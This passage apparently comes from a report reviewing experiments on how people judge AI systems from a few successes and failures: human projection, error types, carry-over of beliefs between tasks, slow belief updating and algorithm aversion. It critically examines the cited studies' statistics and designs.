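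One better option for employers is a structured interview, in which every candidate gets the same questions and the interviewer scores the answers on a fixed scale. Another is a work sample, in which the candidate does part of the job, such as drafting a contract. In 2022 the psychologist Paul Sackett and colleagues re-examined the meta-analyses of hiring methods, which combine many studies of how well each method predicts job performance.

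| Method | Correlation with job performance | Chance that the higher-scoring of two candidates is the better worker |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 64% |
| Work sample | 0.33 | 61% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | 56% |

The correlations are Sackett and colleagues' estimates, and the percentages follow from them if scores and performance are both normally distributed. An influential 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter gave higher figures, including 0.54 for work samples and 0.51 for structured interviews. Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier analyses overcorrected for employers seeing the performance of only the people they hire. Other researchers dispute this, so the exact values remain uncertain. Both reviews found that structured interviews predict performance much better than unstructured ones.

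Even the best of these methods leaves a lot of room for error. Work samples, in which candidates do part of the job, have a correlation with job performance of no more than 0.33, perhaps because they are usually short and cover only a few of the things a worker has to do.

### From accounts and candidates to AI systems

An auditor normally has a list of all recorded transactions and can easily draw a random sample from it. Some AI evaluators have such a list too. A law firm that wants an assistant to summarize the 40,000 contracts in its archive can number them, draw 60 at random and check the summaries. But if the firm wants help with whatever its clients bring next year, nobody can list the tasks. The firm's past requests are the best substitute, though they leave out any new kinds of work. Auditors face a similar gap, according to the PCAOB standard, because sampling only recorded bills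 can't reveal the bills that the company failed to record.

The accounts for a past year also stay the same while the auditor examines them, but a developer may replace a model a month after the firm has tested it. The firm's 60 summaries are then evidence about a system the firm no longer uses.

The interview research differs from AI evaluation mainly in that its correlations, including the 0.33 for work samples, describe people, whose abilities tend to be correlated. An AI system can do the difficult-looking part of a job and miss something that a novice would check, as the models that built the chess application did. An employer can't learn from hiring research whether a work sample predicts an AI system's performance better or worse than a person's.

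People evaluating an AI assistant have a large advantage over interviewers, because the assistant can complete a thousand work samples overnight under identical conditions, while a job candidate will tolerate only one or two. The lawyer could replace her ten questions with several hundred drawn from the firm's files, if she can find people to check the answers.

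## Experiments on what one AI success or failure tells people

Several research teams have shown people how an AI system did on one question and asked how it would do on another. The participants were roughly in the lawyer's position after she had seen the first few answers, but the researchers could check the participants' predictions against what the systems did. Many participants judged the AI partly as they would judge a person, but the results conflict on whether a silly mistake counts more heavily against an AI system than an understandable one.

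### When an answer changes a belief about another question

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, ran an online survey in which people estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. Participants then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks: 57 exam subjects, such as law and chemistry, and 22 puzzles and other exercises meant to be hard for language models. The researchers use the term *human generalization function* for the rule by which people form a belief about one question from the answer they saw to another.

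For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. Such pairs reveal little about how people generalize, so the researchers trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change a belief, and used it to pick most of the pairs in later rounds. They collected 18,972 examples in total. Given one pair that changed people's beliefs and one that did not, BERT ranked them correctly 81% of the time, compared with 69% for a simple rule based only on whether the first answer was right and whether both questions came from the same task. People's inferences therefore follow a pattern that depends on what the questions are about.

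Leaving an estimate unchanged after seeing an answer may often be an error, just as overgeneralizing is. Suppose the unnamed model is equally likely to be a strong one, which gets 85% of questions right on every task, or a weak one, which gets 40%. Before seeing any answer, a careful observer should expect it to get 62.5% right. One right answer should raise that estimate to about 71%, even for an unrelated task, and one wrong answer should lower it to 49%. Real models are less uniform than this, but their scores on different benchmarks are strongly correlated, so an answer about a television series is still weak evidence about arithmetic.

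In this example, a wrong answer changes the estimate more than a right one, and the survey participants reacted similarly. Vafa and colleagues used BERT to predict people's reactions to 10,000 random pairs of questions. On average, it predicted a 0.46 chance that a person would change their estimate if the AI got the first question wrong, and a 0.32 chance if the AI got it right. Both figures may be too high for random pairs, because BERT learned from pairs that the researchers had picked as likely to change beliefs. The figures also measure how often beliefs change, not by how much, so they can't establish that people overreact to failures.

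Difficulty also seems to matter. According to BERT's predictions, seeing a model answer a basic question about colours correctly would hardly affect people's beliefs about whether it can answer a complex chemistry question, but seeing it get the colour question wrong often would. One participant explained a change in belief by saying "The LLM had a problem with an easy question". This reasoning is sensible when applied to a person, but whether it works for a language model depends on whether easy and hard questions require the same ability.

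### Do stronger models mislead people more?

Vafa and colleagues also asked what happens when people use these beliefs to decide where to rely on a model. In their example, one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. A user who tries the first model a little may correctly conclude that it does only arithmetic, so she gives it only arithmetic problems and it gets them all right. If she concludes that the second model can do mathematics in general and gives it equal amounts of all three kinds, it gets only two thirds right, a lower success rate than that of the less capable model. Whether she is worse off depends on how much harm the errors do, since she also gets correct calculus answers that the first model could not have provided.

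To measure this for real models, the researchers scored each belief b, between 0 and 1, against the outcome y, which is 1 if the model's answer was right and 0 if it was wrong:

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

The first term rewards confidence in right answers, and the second rewards doubt about wrong ones. α is the weight on wrong answers relative to right ones. If the user gains 1 from using a right answer and loses α from using a wrong one, she should rely on the model only when b is above α/(1 + α). An α of 1 therefore corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%, and an α of 99 to 99%. Vafa and colleagues divided each model's average by the highest value it could have reached, so a score of 1 would mean perfect prediction.

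They scored eight models, four of which appear here. All eight are now old.

| Model | 50% threshold | 90% threshold | 95% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 scored highest of the eight models at the 50% threshold and lowest at 99%, where Alpaca, a small and weak model, came first. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence, which makes these models do worse when mistakes have serious consequences.

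The evidence for the reversal is thin. At the 99% threshold, the best and worst models differ by only 0.013. The scores come from 500 sampled pairs of questions and are given without margins of error. The beliefs are also simulated. For each pair, the researchers used BERT to predict whether a person would change their estimate, then moved the estimate towards the average belief survey participants held after a right or wrong answer.

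A further problem would remain even with unlimited data. When α is 99, nearly all of the score comes from questions the model got wrong. GPT-4's score of 0.379 therefore means that the simulated users were on average about 62% confident in its wrong answers, compared with about 61% for Alpaca. People should be more confident in a stronger model, and if they can't tell which of its answers are wrong, they will be more confident in those too. Suppose a user knows that one model gets 30% of questions right and another gets 85% right, and assigns those probabilities to every question. The stronger model then scores higher at the 50% threshold (0.75 against 0.58) but far lower at the 99% threshold (0.19 against 0.70). The reversal is therefore not in itself a sign of false confidence, since a perfectly calibrated user also produces it.

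The score also gives partial credit where a real threshold would give none. Someone who requires 99% confidence and is 62% confident will not use the answer at all, whichever model it came from. The calculus example is still a valid warning that a better model can do worse in use, but these scores don't establish that GPT-4 did worse.

### Human projection

In *Human Learning about AI* (2025), Harvard economists Bnaya Dreyfuss and Raphaël Raux propose that an error on an easy question counts for so much because people apply to AI a theory that works for people. They call this *human projection*, the assumption that whatever predicts human performance, such as how hard people find a problem, also predicts AI performance. Their account has two parts.

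The first part is a model of ability, in which people think of whoever is answering as having a single level of ability in a subject, and of each problem as having a level of difficulty. Ability raises the chance of success and difficulty lowers it. Successes on hard problems and failures on easy ones are the most informative. Suppose a strong pupil solves 95% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, while a weak pupil solves 80% and 15%. A success on a hard problem favours the pupil being strong by 4 to 1, compared with about 1.2 to 1 for a success on an easy problem. A failure on an easy problem favours the pupil being weak by 4 to 1, compared with about 2 to 1 for a failure on a hard problem.

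The other part concerns how people judge what is difficult for an AI system:

perceived AI difficulty = λ × human difficulty + (1 − λ) × actual AI difficulty

If λ is 0, people know exactly what the system finds hard, and if λ is 1, they assume it finds hard the same tasks that people do. Dreyfuss and Raux show that a value in between can come from sensible reasoning, in which a person uses human difficulty as a first guess and adjusts it using vague information about the AI.

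The test of the theory used 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test, and measured a problem's difficulty as the share of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% of the problems, and did about equally well on those that people found easy and hard. That result is now out of date, but it gave the experiment a case in which a problem's difficulty for people was useless for predicting whether the AI would solve it.

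In the belief experiment, 911 people predicted ChatGPT's answers and 222 others predicted those of a randomly chosen person. All of them first tried the problems themselves, and they earned money for accurate predictions. The first group expected ChatGPT to solve about 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest, which overestimated it on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones. The second group expected a random person to solve about 85% of the easiest and 30% of the hardest.

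The slope was about half as steep for ChatGPT as for a person. This could mean that people project only partly, or that they project fully onto something they consider very good at mathematics, since difficulty affects a strong pupil less. Dreyfuss and Raux found that among the participants who were most optimistic about other people, the slope for a person was almost the same as for ChatGPT.

The participants then estimated ChatGPT's chance of solving another problem, which was always a hard one. They saw ChatGPT succeed or fail on a different problem and revised their estimate. A success raised the estimate more if people found the solved problem hard. According to the fitted slope, success on the hardest problem used raised the estimate about 13 percentage points more than success on the easiest. A failure lowered the estimate more if the problem was easy, but the difference between the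 easiest and hardest problems was only about 5 points.

Similarity between problems might also explain the larger effect, for successes. Participants always made predictions about a hard problem, so they may have given more weight to a success on another hard problem because the two were similar, without thinking about ability at all. For failures, similarity should make a failure on a hard problem lower expectations more than a failure on an easy one. Easy failures still lowered expectations more, so this smaller effect is the better evidence for projection.

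Dreyfuss and Raux do not call projection a bias. A typical user knows almost nothing about how an AI system works, so what people find hard is a reasonable first guess at where the system will fail. Without that guess, the user would have to learn about each kind of problem separately, which would take longer. How much the guess misleads people depends on how well human difficulty predicts the system's results. For example, it predicts newer agents' success on METR's tasks quite well across a wide range of difficulty, but poorly within narrow bands.

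### Deciding what to delegate

People who rank humans and an AI system on a single scale of ability will tend to use the AI for everything or for nothing. Suppose an AI does better than people at hard problems and worse at easy ones. A person who fully projects human difficulty onto the AI sees it succeed at the hard problems, concludes that it is more able than people, and gives it the easy ones too. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that for such a person, a sensible division of labour is never stable. Using no AI is always stable, because a person who never uses the system sees nothing that could change their mind.

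They tested this in an experiment with two kinds of problems. People solved 78% of the easy kind and 23% of the hard kind, while the AI solved 66% of each. Participants decided 60 times, 30 for each kind, whether to give a problem to the AI or to a random person, and after each decision they saw whether their choice had succeeded. At the end they chose who should do ten more problems of each kind. The best choice was to use the AI only for the hard ones.

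Half of the participants used an AI called Morgan, which had a human-like logo, text that appeared as if someone were typing it, and instructions in the active voice. The other half used a "black box" that the instructions described without human references.

| | Human-like AI (59 people) | Black box (58 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Used the AI for both kinds of problem | 34% | 15% |
| Used the AI only for hard problems, the best choice | 55% | 73% |

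Over-adoption was therefore less than half as common with the black box. The 19-percentage-point difference is uncertain, with a 95% range from about 4 to 35. In an earlier run of the experiment with 309 people, Dreyfuss and Raux also found less over-adoption with the black box, but participants did not make the best choice more often. They thought many of those participants had misjudged which problems people find hard, so they told the second group that one kind of problem came from grade school and the other from high school.

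More than half of the participants chose the best division even with the human-like AI, so most did not project fully. Some over-adoption would also occur without any projection. If a participant gave half of the easy problems to the AI and half to people, the AI would outperform the people by chance about 15% of the time. But chance affects both groups equally, so it doesn't explain the difference between them.

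The black-box framing also made people less optimistic about the AI from the start, and they assigned it fewer problems. General caution could explain part of the effect, although the difference remained when Dreyfuss and Raux adjusted for initial beliefs. The relationship between participants' beliefs is better evidence that the framing weakened projection. Participants who thought the human-like AI was good at hard problems tended to think it was good at easy ones too, but with the black box, these beliefs were unrelated by the end.

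The mistake had a fairly small effect. Using the AI for all 20 final problems would yield 13.2 correct solutions on average, compared with 14.4 for the best choice and 10.1 for using only people. In this setting, trusting the AI too much meant losing far fewer correct solutions than rejecting it.

### Parents and a chatbot's odd mistakes

Dreyfuss and Raux's field experiment used Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey matches each question to an answer that staff have checked in advance. When it fails, it usually gives a good answer to the wrong question. Some of these failures look understandable and others absurd. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is useless but related, while advice on brands of baby food looks ridiculous.

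The researchers found five pairs of real conversations in which users had asked the same thing in different words. A separate group of parents rated both answers in each pair as about equally useless, but judged one a much more reasonable misunderstanding than the other. In the experiment, 905 people who were parents, expecting a child or hoping to have one saw three useful answers followed by two useless ones, which were reasonable misunderstandings for one group and unreasonable ones for the other.

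After seeing Dewey fail, both groups lowered their estimates of how often it answers correctly, but the drop was 80% larger in the group that saw unreasonable failures. At the end, participants could choose a link to the chatbot or to a collection of articles. Of those who had seen reasonable failures, 49% chose the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who had seen unreasonable ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group (about 15 people) and 1.3% of the second (about 6 people) used Dewey. With so few users, the difference in use could easily have been much smaller or larger.

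The experiment establishes that people care how an AI system fails and not just how often, but it is less clear that they were wrong to. Dreyfuss and Raux argue that an absurd answer reveals little about Dewey's quality, since the software measures similarity differently from people and most of its answers are useful. The participants did not know this, and for all they knew, a chatbot that confuses car seats with baby food was worse than one that confuses two questions about car seats. To test whether people are generally mistaken to judge a chatbot as worse because of an odd error, someone would have to compare many chatbots and see whether the ones that make such errors are less accurate overall.

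An odd error can be safer than a plausible one because it is easier to notice. A parent will see at once that an answer about baby food is irrelevant, but may follow advice that nearly fits the question.

### An experiment in which easy errors did not cost more

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, expected to find the same pattern but did not. Their 577 American participants watched an AI tool draw ten diagrams from written descriptions. The simplest diagrams had three boxes in a row, and the most complex had seven boxes with a branch. The tool made one, three or five errors, all on the simplest diagrams for half of the participants and all on the most complex for the other half.

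Participants then saw a summary of the error rate and bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where a success would earn them 50 cents. The computer drew a random price, and participants who had bid at least that much paid that price and used the tool. Under these rules, participants do best by bidding exactly what the chance is worth.

More errors led to lower bids, which averaged 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. But participants who had seen errors on easy diagrams bid 23 cents on average and those who had seen errors on hard ones bid 25, a difference that was not statistically significant.

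There could still be a small effect despite this null result. The researchers planned a sample large enough to detect a difference of about 5 cents, but even two additional errors lowered bids by only 2 or 3 cents. The data are compatible with an effect of that size for errors on easy diagrams.

Several features of the design could also explain why projection had less influence here than in the mathematics experiment:

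- **Ten observations and a summary.** Dreyfuss and Raux's participants saw a single success or failure before they revised their beliefs, and had to decide for themselves what it meant. Anthis and colleagues' participants saw ten results and then read the error rate. With a percentage in front of them, they had less need to infer the tool's ability from the kind of mistake it made.
- **A visible pattern.** The ten diagrams ran from simple to complex or the other way round, which made it easy to notice where the errors were. Someone who learned that the tool failed on simple diagrams should have bid less for those and more for complex ones. The new diagrams included two easy, four middling and two hard ones, so these adjustments would roughly cancel out in the average bid.
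- **A narrower range of difficulty.** The hardest mathematics problems defeated more than three quarters of adults. Most adults could draw even the most complex diagram with a little patience, so an error on a simple one may not have seemed much more surprising.
- **Bids instead of stated beliefs.** A bid also depends on how much a person likes gambling and whether they trust themselves to write a good description. In a questionnaire about how useful AI is in general, ratings did fall significantly more after easy errors, though this was only a supplementary measure.

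Bids also changed fairly little with the error rate. A risk-neutral participant who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate they had seen should have bid about 45 cents after one error in ten and 25 cents after five, a drop of 20 cents. The actual drop was 6 cents. Participants had to write their own descriptions for the new diagrams, which could justify some of their reluctance to adjust their bids. But the small drop also fits the laboratory finding that people infer too little from a summary of several observations.

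Anthis and colleagues found one group that did react as they had expected. Among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, those who saw five easy errors bid less than those who saw five hard ones. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs replication. If the result holds up, human projection may be strongest in people who know little about AI and may weaken as they hear more about its strange failures.

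The diagram experiment therefore doesn't refute human projection. Projection may be stronger when an evaluator sees one striking answer, as the lawyer might in a sales meeting, than when she sees an orderly series of results with a final score.

### How the answer looks

Participants in these experiments usually knew whether an answer was right, but evaluators often have to judge that from the answer itself. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) studied how well people do this by showing 301 participants multiple-choice or trivia questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o, and asking how likely each answer was to be correct.

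People could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, a participant would have rated the right one as more likely to be correct about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities would have been higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time. These probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' reliability that their explanations did not convey.

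On the multiple-choice questions, participants were also too confident overall. This may be partly because Steyvers and colleagues chose questions that evenly covered the whole range of model confidence, and GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 got only about half of them right. A participant who expected the models to do as well as they do on ordinary questions would have looked overconfident here.

The comparisons of different explanations avoid this problem because they all used the same questions. The researchers had the models write long explanations, short ones, or just a statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People also trusted an answer much less if it began with "I am not sure".

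Such wording can also help people, because they respond to it. In the cases Steyvers and colleagues examined where the stated confidence happened to match the model's internal probability, participants' estimates were more accurate, and they distinguished better between right and wrong answers. But the participants' own final answers did not improve, since most of them lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one.

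This experiment measured people's belief in the answer they were looking at, not their expectations about other questions or tasks. It still matters for generalizing because an evaluator who believes a wrong answer counts it as a success. Suppose an assistant gets seven out of ten questions right, but long, confident explanations convince the evaluator that two of the three wrong answers are also right. She records nine successes. Using the uniform prior from the lawyer's calculations, she then estimates a success rate of 83% instead of 67%, and she bases her conclusions about other tasks on the inflated figure.

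Another cue is the intermediate reasoning that many models write out, which many products display in full or in summary, often under labels such as "thinking" or "planning". Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that such displays encourage overgeneralizing because the steps look like human thought, so people credit the system with an understanding that would also help it on other tasks. They call the resulting error, taking strong performance on a narrow task as proof of broad competence, a fallacy of composition. In their example, doctors trust a model with rarer diseases because it detects pneumonia well on chest scans. They add that people defer to a system that seems human only if they also think it knows more than they do.

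The argument is plausible, but Lack and colleagues ran no experiment, and most of the studies they cite concern whether people accept a particular recommendation. In one, explanations made lay people more likely to follow incorrect advice about skin conditions, while experienced doctors were more resistant. To test the claim about generalizing, researchers could show two groups the same correct answer, include the reasoning for only one group, and ask both about a different task. The nearest existing evidence is the experiment with Morgan and the black box, where the human-like presentation led more people to use the AI for both kinds of problem, but that presentation did not include any reasoning about the problems.

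Calling the inference a fallacy goes a little too far, because success on one task can be some evidence about performance on another. Seeing the system's reasoning can even make an evaluator more cautious, if she can follow it and notices that the system reached the right answer through faulty steps.

### Predicting an AI and predicting a person

If people judge AI as they judge other people, their predictions should be better for people. Vafa and colleagues tested this in a small follow-up with chemistry questions and logic puzzles. Participants saw an answer without knowing whether a person or a language model had given it, then predicted how the same respondent would do on another question. Their confident predictions, of both right and wrong answers, were correct more often when the respondent was a person. The result is tentative because the human answers came from only 15 people and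 covered two tasks. But it is in some ways better evidence of misplaced expectations than the scores at the 99% threshold, because it uses people's actual predictions rather than predictions simulated with BERT.

In *Human control redressed*, Kandul, Micheli and colleagues (2023) found a similar gap in a video game in which players land a spaceship between two flags. After playing 30 rounds, 119 students in Zurich watched the first half to three quarters of recorded landings and predicted whether each would succeed. An AI had flown 20 of the landings and a human 20, and the researchers chose recordings so that both succeeded equally often. The human tended to steady the ship above the target and descend, while the AI often came down outside the flags and then slid along the ground to get between them.

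The students correctly predicted the outcomes of about 67% of the human landings and about 58% of the AI's. Since 60% of the landings succeeded, predicting success every time would have been slightly more accurate for the AI's landings than the students' predictions were. The gap was about the same when the students didn't know which landings were the AI's, so it came from the AI's unfamiliar way of flying rather than from knowing that an AI was flying.

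Participants also didn't notice that their accuracy differed between the AI and the human. When asked how many predictions they had got right, they gave about the same number for each. They received no feedback between predictions, and might have learned the AI's style if they had. An evaluator who never checks her predictions against the outcomes also lacks this feedback.

Students who landed the ship more often themselves were also no better at predicting the AI or the human, but they thought they were. A student whose own success rate was 10 percentage points higher estimated their prediction accuracy about 2 points higher. The task was simple and few students were good at it, so it is uncertain how far this applies to professionals. If it does, an experienced contract lawyer may feel confident predicting where an assistant will go wrong on contracts, yet be no better at it than her trainee.

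## Experiments on impressions carried between tasks and systems

Participants in the AI experiments described so far mostly saw one to ten answers before judging a system. People who use an assistant at work see many more, switch between tasks and eventually try another company's product. Experiments on these later stages suggest that people carry part of their impression to each new task or product and are slow to revise it.

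### From one task to the next

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 Americans use a simulated AI assistant to spot grammatical errors, plan day trips and answer questions about pictures. The researchers scripted the assistant's answers so that it got 30% of the grammar items right, 60% of the travel items and 90% of the picture items. Participants did ten items of each task, with the tasks in random order. For each item, they chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would get the next item right.

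*Carry-over* is the part of a belief formed on one task that a person brings to the next task with the same system. Biswas and colleagues estimated it in several ways.

| Comparison | Difference in starting belief on the next task |
|---|---|
| People whose final belief on the previous task was 10 points higher | 4.3 points |
| The same, partly adjusted for lasting differences between people | 3.0 points |
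| One person after two different tasks, where one final belief was 10 points higher | 0.4 points (not significant) |
| People who had seen the AI be 10 points more accurate on the previous task | 0.9 points |

The paper's main result, a carry-over of 3 to 4 points for every 10, comes from the first two rows. Part of that probably reflects some people's high expectations of any machine rather than carry-over. Participants who scored one point higher on a five-point scale of general trust in automation gave starting estimates about 8 points higher on each task. Someone with high general trust will end one task with a high estimate and start the next with another, even if they learned nothing from the first.

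Comparing each participant only with themselves removes these lasting differences and leaves almost no carry-over. But this method probably underestimates carry-over. Someone who happens to start the second task with an unusually high estimate will tend to finish it high as well, then start the third task closer to their normal level. This looks like negative carry-over in the data.

The last row is the most trustworthy because the order of the tasks was random. Other things equal, participants who had just seen the AI get 90% of items right started the next task with a belief in the AI about 5 points higher than those who had just seen it get 30% right. Impressions did carry over, but only slightly here, and this had little effect on what people did. A belief 10 points higher raised the odds that a participant would let the AI answer by about 20%, so 5 points would raise them by about 10%.

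### How much carry-over is right

Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over of beliefs between tasks as irrational. They expect rational users to reset their beliefs for each task, because a system's performance may vary between tasks. But a full reset is correct only if success on one task gives no information about success on another. AI abilities tend to be correlated, so users should carry over some of their beliefs, though this leaves open how much.

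Suppose that, across all the assistants the lawyer might have been given, success rates on contract law and tax law have the same spread and a correlation of ρ. Her best guess for tax law should then move by ρ points for every point her estimate for contract law moves. A carry-over of 3 points for every 10 is therefore right if ρ is 0.3. If ρ is 0.79, the average correlation between benchmarks in Zhu's data, the right carry-over is nearly 8 points.

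By this standard, the participants may have carried over too little. A user who starts at 65% and gives that belief the weight of ten observations should be at 47.5% after three right answers out of ten and at 77.5% after nine, a gap of 30 points. If she assumes a ρ of 0.5, half of that gap, or 15 points, should reappear in her starting belief on the next task. The gap in the experiment was about 5 points, which would be right for a ρ a little under 0.2.

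Biswas and colleagues chose the three accuracies to reflect how hard such tasks typically are for AI systems. A user who knew that 30% is normal for the grammar task and 90% for the picture task would have concluded that this assistant was average at both, and would not have let its grammar result lower their expectations for the picture task.

The participants evidently didn't know this. After adjustment for their previous belief, their starting beliefs for the three tasks differed by less than 3 points, although the AI's accuracy differed by up to 60. On average they started about 30 points away from the true figure, so a carry-over of 5 points is a minor problem by comparison. They mainly lacked a sense of how well AI systems in general do at the new task.

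The third task would better test whether people carry impressions over sensibly. By then, a participant had seen the same assistant do well at one task and much worse at another, which is evidence that its abilities are uneven. A careful person would therefore carry over less from the second task to the third than from the first to the second. Biswas and colleagues estimated a single slope for both transitions, so their estimate cannot show whether participants did this.

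### Reports that did not move

Participants also learned slowly within each task. To find out how fast they should have learned, Biswas and colleagues asked them before each task what they would believe after one right answer and after one wrong answer. The researchers used the replies to calculate the weight of each starting belief, measured in observations. For example, a person who starts at 60% with a weight of ten observations should drop to 54.5% after a wrong answer.

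On average, participants moved about half as far as this calculation implied, so the person in the example would drop by about 3 points instead of 5.5. The calculation uses participants' own replies, so they moved less than they had said they would. Many replies made no sense, such as those that implied more confidence after an error than after a success, so the strictest analysis used only 3,430 updates. Looser rules that kept more data gave nearly the same result.

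In August 2026, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju reanalysed the data in *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) and found that "half as far" described few individual reports. Participants left their estimate unchanged after 67.3% of the items. Among the reports that changed, the average change was 0.949 times the Bayesian one, with a 95% range from 0.83 to 1.08.

Biswas and colleagues warn that their analysis included only the reports that had moved, and that this selection can itself raise the measured speed of learning. The result therefore does not establish that people learn almost perfectly whenever they pay attention. Suppose a user sees several errors in a row, and each should lower her estimate by 6 points. She learns at half the correct speed, so her belief falls by only 3 points each time. If she moves the slider only when her belief is at least 6 points from her last report, her reports will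 alternate between no change and a drop of 6. An analyst who looks only at the drops will find that each matches the Bayesian step exactly, although the user has learned half of what she should.

An unchanged report is just as ambiguous. The participant may have learned nothing, changed their mind too little to bother reporting it, rounded to the nearest ten or grown tired of a question they had to answer 30 times. Fatigue could explain why participants changed about 37% of their reports after each of the first three items of a task, compared with 29% to 33% after later items. But fatigue was not the only influence, because participants were more likely to change their reports when the result was more surprising.

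Participants who never changed their estimates during the session started about as far from the AI's true accuracy as the others did, so they didn't leave their estimates alone because they were already right. By the end of a task, they were still off by about 30 points on average, while the others had reduced their error to 21.

If these reports reflect real beliefs, giving evaluators more results may do little by itself. A manager who has settled on "about 70%" could watch an assistant fail repeatedly and still give the same figure. Asking her to write down a prediction and compare it with the running total would then help, though the experiment didn't test this.

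### First impressions and agreement

In probability theory, the order of a set of results does not affect the final belief, provided that the system stays the same. An evaluator should reach the same belief after ten successes followed by ten failures as after ten failures followed by ten successes.

Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, tested whether the order in which people see a system's correct outputs and errors affects their trust in it. Participants used a system that helped them review arthropods, the group that includes insects and spiders, and rated their trust eight times. Those who knew the subject reported higher average trust if they saw correct outputs early than if they saw errors early. Order made no significant difference for the others, presumably because they couldn't tell which outputs were wrong.

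Average trust over the whole session is a poor measure of a lasting first impression, though. A reasonable user might rate her trust after each output as the share correct so far. Her eight ratings would average 82% if she saw four correct outputs and then four errors, and 18% if she saw the errors first, but she would end at 50% in both cases. To show that a first impression distorts judgment, researchers need to compare trust at the end, after everyone has seen the same outputs.

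The result reveals a risk for experts. A lawyer can recognize a bad answer about a contract, so a poor start could put her off an assistant that a less knowledgeable colleague keeps using.

Users often don't learn whether an AI was right. Lu and Yin (2021) studied this situation in three randomized experiments, reported in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*. They found that people rely more on a model that agrees with them on questions where they feel confident. The influence of this agreement changed once participants learned the model's overall accuracy, and it also depended on how confident they were when they disagreed with the model.

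Agreement with a model is a reasonable clue to its competence if the evaluator is usually right. Suppose she gets 80% of yes-or-no questions right, a strong model gets 90% and a weak one 60%, and all make their errors independently. She will agree with the strong model 74% of the time and with the weak one 56% of the time. Each agreement favours the strong model over the weak one by about 1.3 to 1, compared with 1.5 to 1 for an answer she knows to be correct. If she gets only 60% of the questions right, the ratio falls to about 1.1 to 1. It therefore makes sense to give more weight to questions she is confident about, as long as her confidence reflects real knowledge.

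If an evaluator counts each disagreement with the strong model as an error, she will estimate its success rate at 74% instead of the true 90%. The model is right in 69% of their disagreements, and these are the cases where it could help her most.

If the evaluator and the model share a misconception, such as a popular but legally wrong belief about contracts, their agreement will make her more confident in both herself and the model. Looking up a sample of the answers they agree on would reveal the error, but people seldom check an answer they already believe.

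### Giving up on an algorithm after an error

In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey described *algorithm aversion*, in which people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) summarizes the finding that people had no preference between an algorithm and a human adviser when they knew nothing about the performance of either, but after seeing errors reduced their reliance on the algorithm more than on the person. According to Biswas and colleagues, a few visible errors could have this effect even when the algorithm was the better adviser.

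It can be reasonable to lose more confidence in an algorithm than in a human expert after each makes an error. Someone might think an algorithm's error rate is equally likely to be 0% or 30%. One bad forecast rules out 0%, so the error rate she expects should double from 15% to 30%. If she already knows that a human expert makes bad forecasts 40% of the time, one more should hardly change her opinion of him. She is right to lose more confidence in the algorithm, but she would be wrong to switch to the expert, because his error rate is still higher.

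Later research makes the effect look less general than its name suggests. Longoni and colleagues report that in a 2021 study by Berger and others, the extra loss of reliance did not occur when the algorithm could learn from its mistakes. *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?* (2023) followed people through a series of forecasts in which a generally good adviser gave bad advice. It found no algorithm aversion immediately after the bad advice, and the estimates suggested that people valued the algorithm more over time. With only 87 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

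People may also start with a preference for algorithms. In six experiments published in 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore found that lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. Participants made estimates about an image and forecast which songs would be popular and who would find whom attractive. Researchers asked to predict the outcome expected the opposite. The experimental results are compatible with Dietvorst's, because people can prefer algorithms before they see any errors and lose that preference afterwards.

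Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, separates two reasons why someone might reject an algorithm. They may believe it is less able than a person, or they may dislike using it however able it is. In a preregistered experiment, participants evaluated answers to economic questions, with varying information about whether a person or an algorithm had written them, and did not systematically favour the human answers. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (2024), a review, also discusses moral qualms and the wish to keep control, neither of which is a belief about competence. Rejecting an algorithm therefore does not by itself show that someone thinks it is less competent. A doctor who stops using a diagnostic tool after one error, for example, may still think it is more accurate than she is.

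The kind of error also seems to matter. Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman report four experiments on "blatant" mistakes, which even people with little expertise confidently recognize as mistakes. Participants relied less on an algorithm after seeing it make such mistakes, but the effect was weaker when the researchers had first increased the participants' expertise. One possible reason is that people who know little about a task can recognize only the algorithm's most blatant errors and have to judge it by those, while more knowledgeable people can also see what it gets right. These findings agree more with the result for Dewey, the parenting chatbot, than with the diagram experiment, where easy errors were not significantly more damaging than hard ones.

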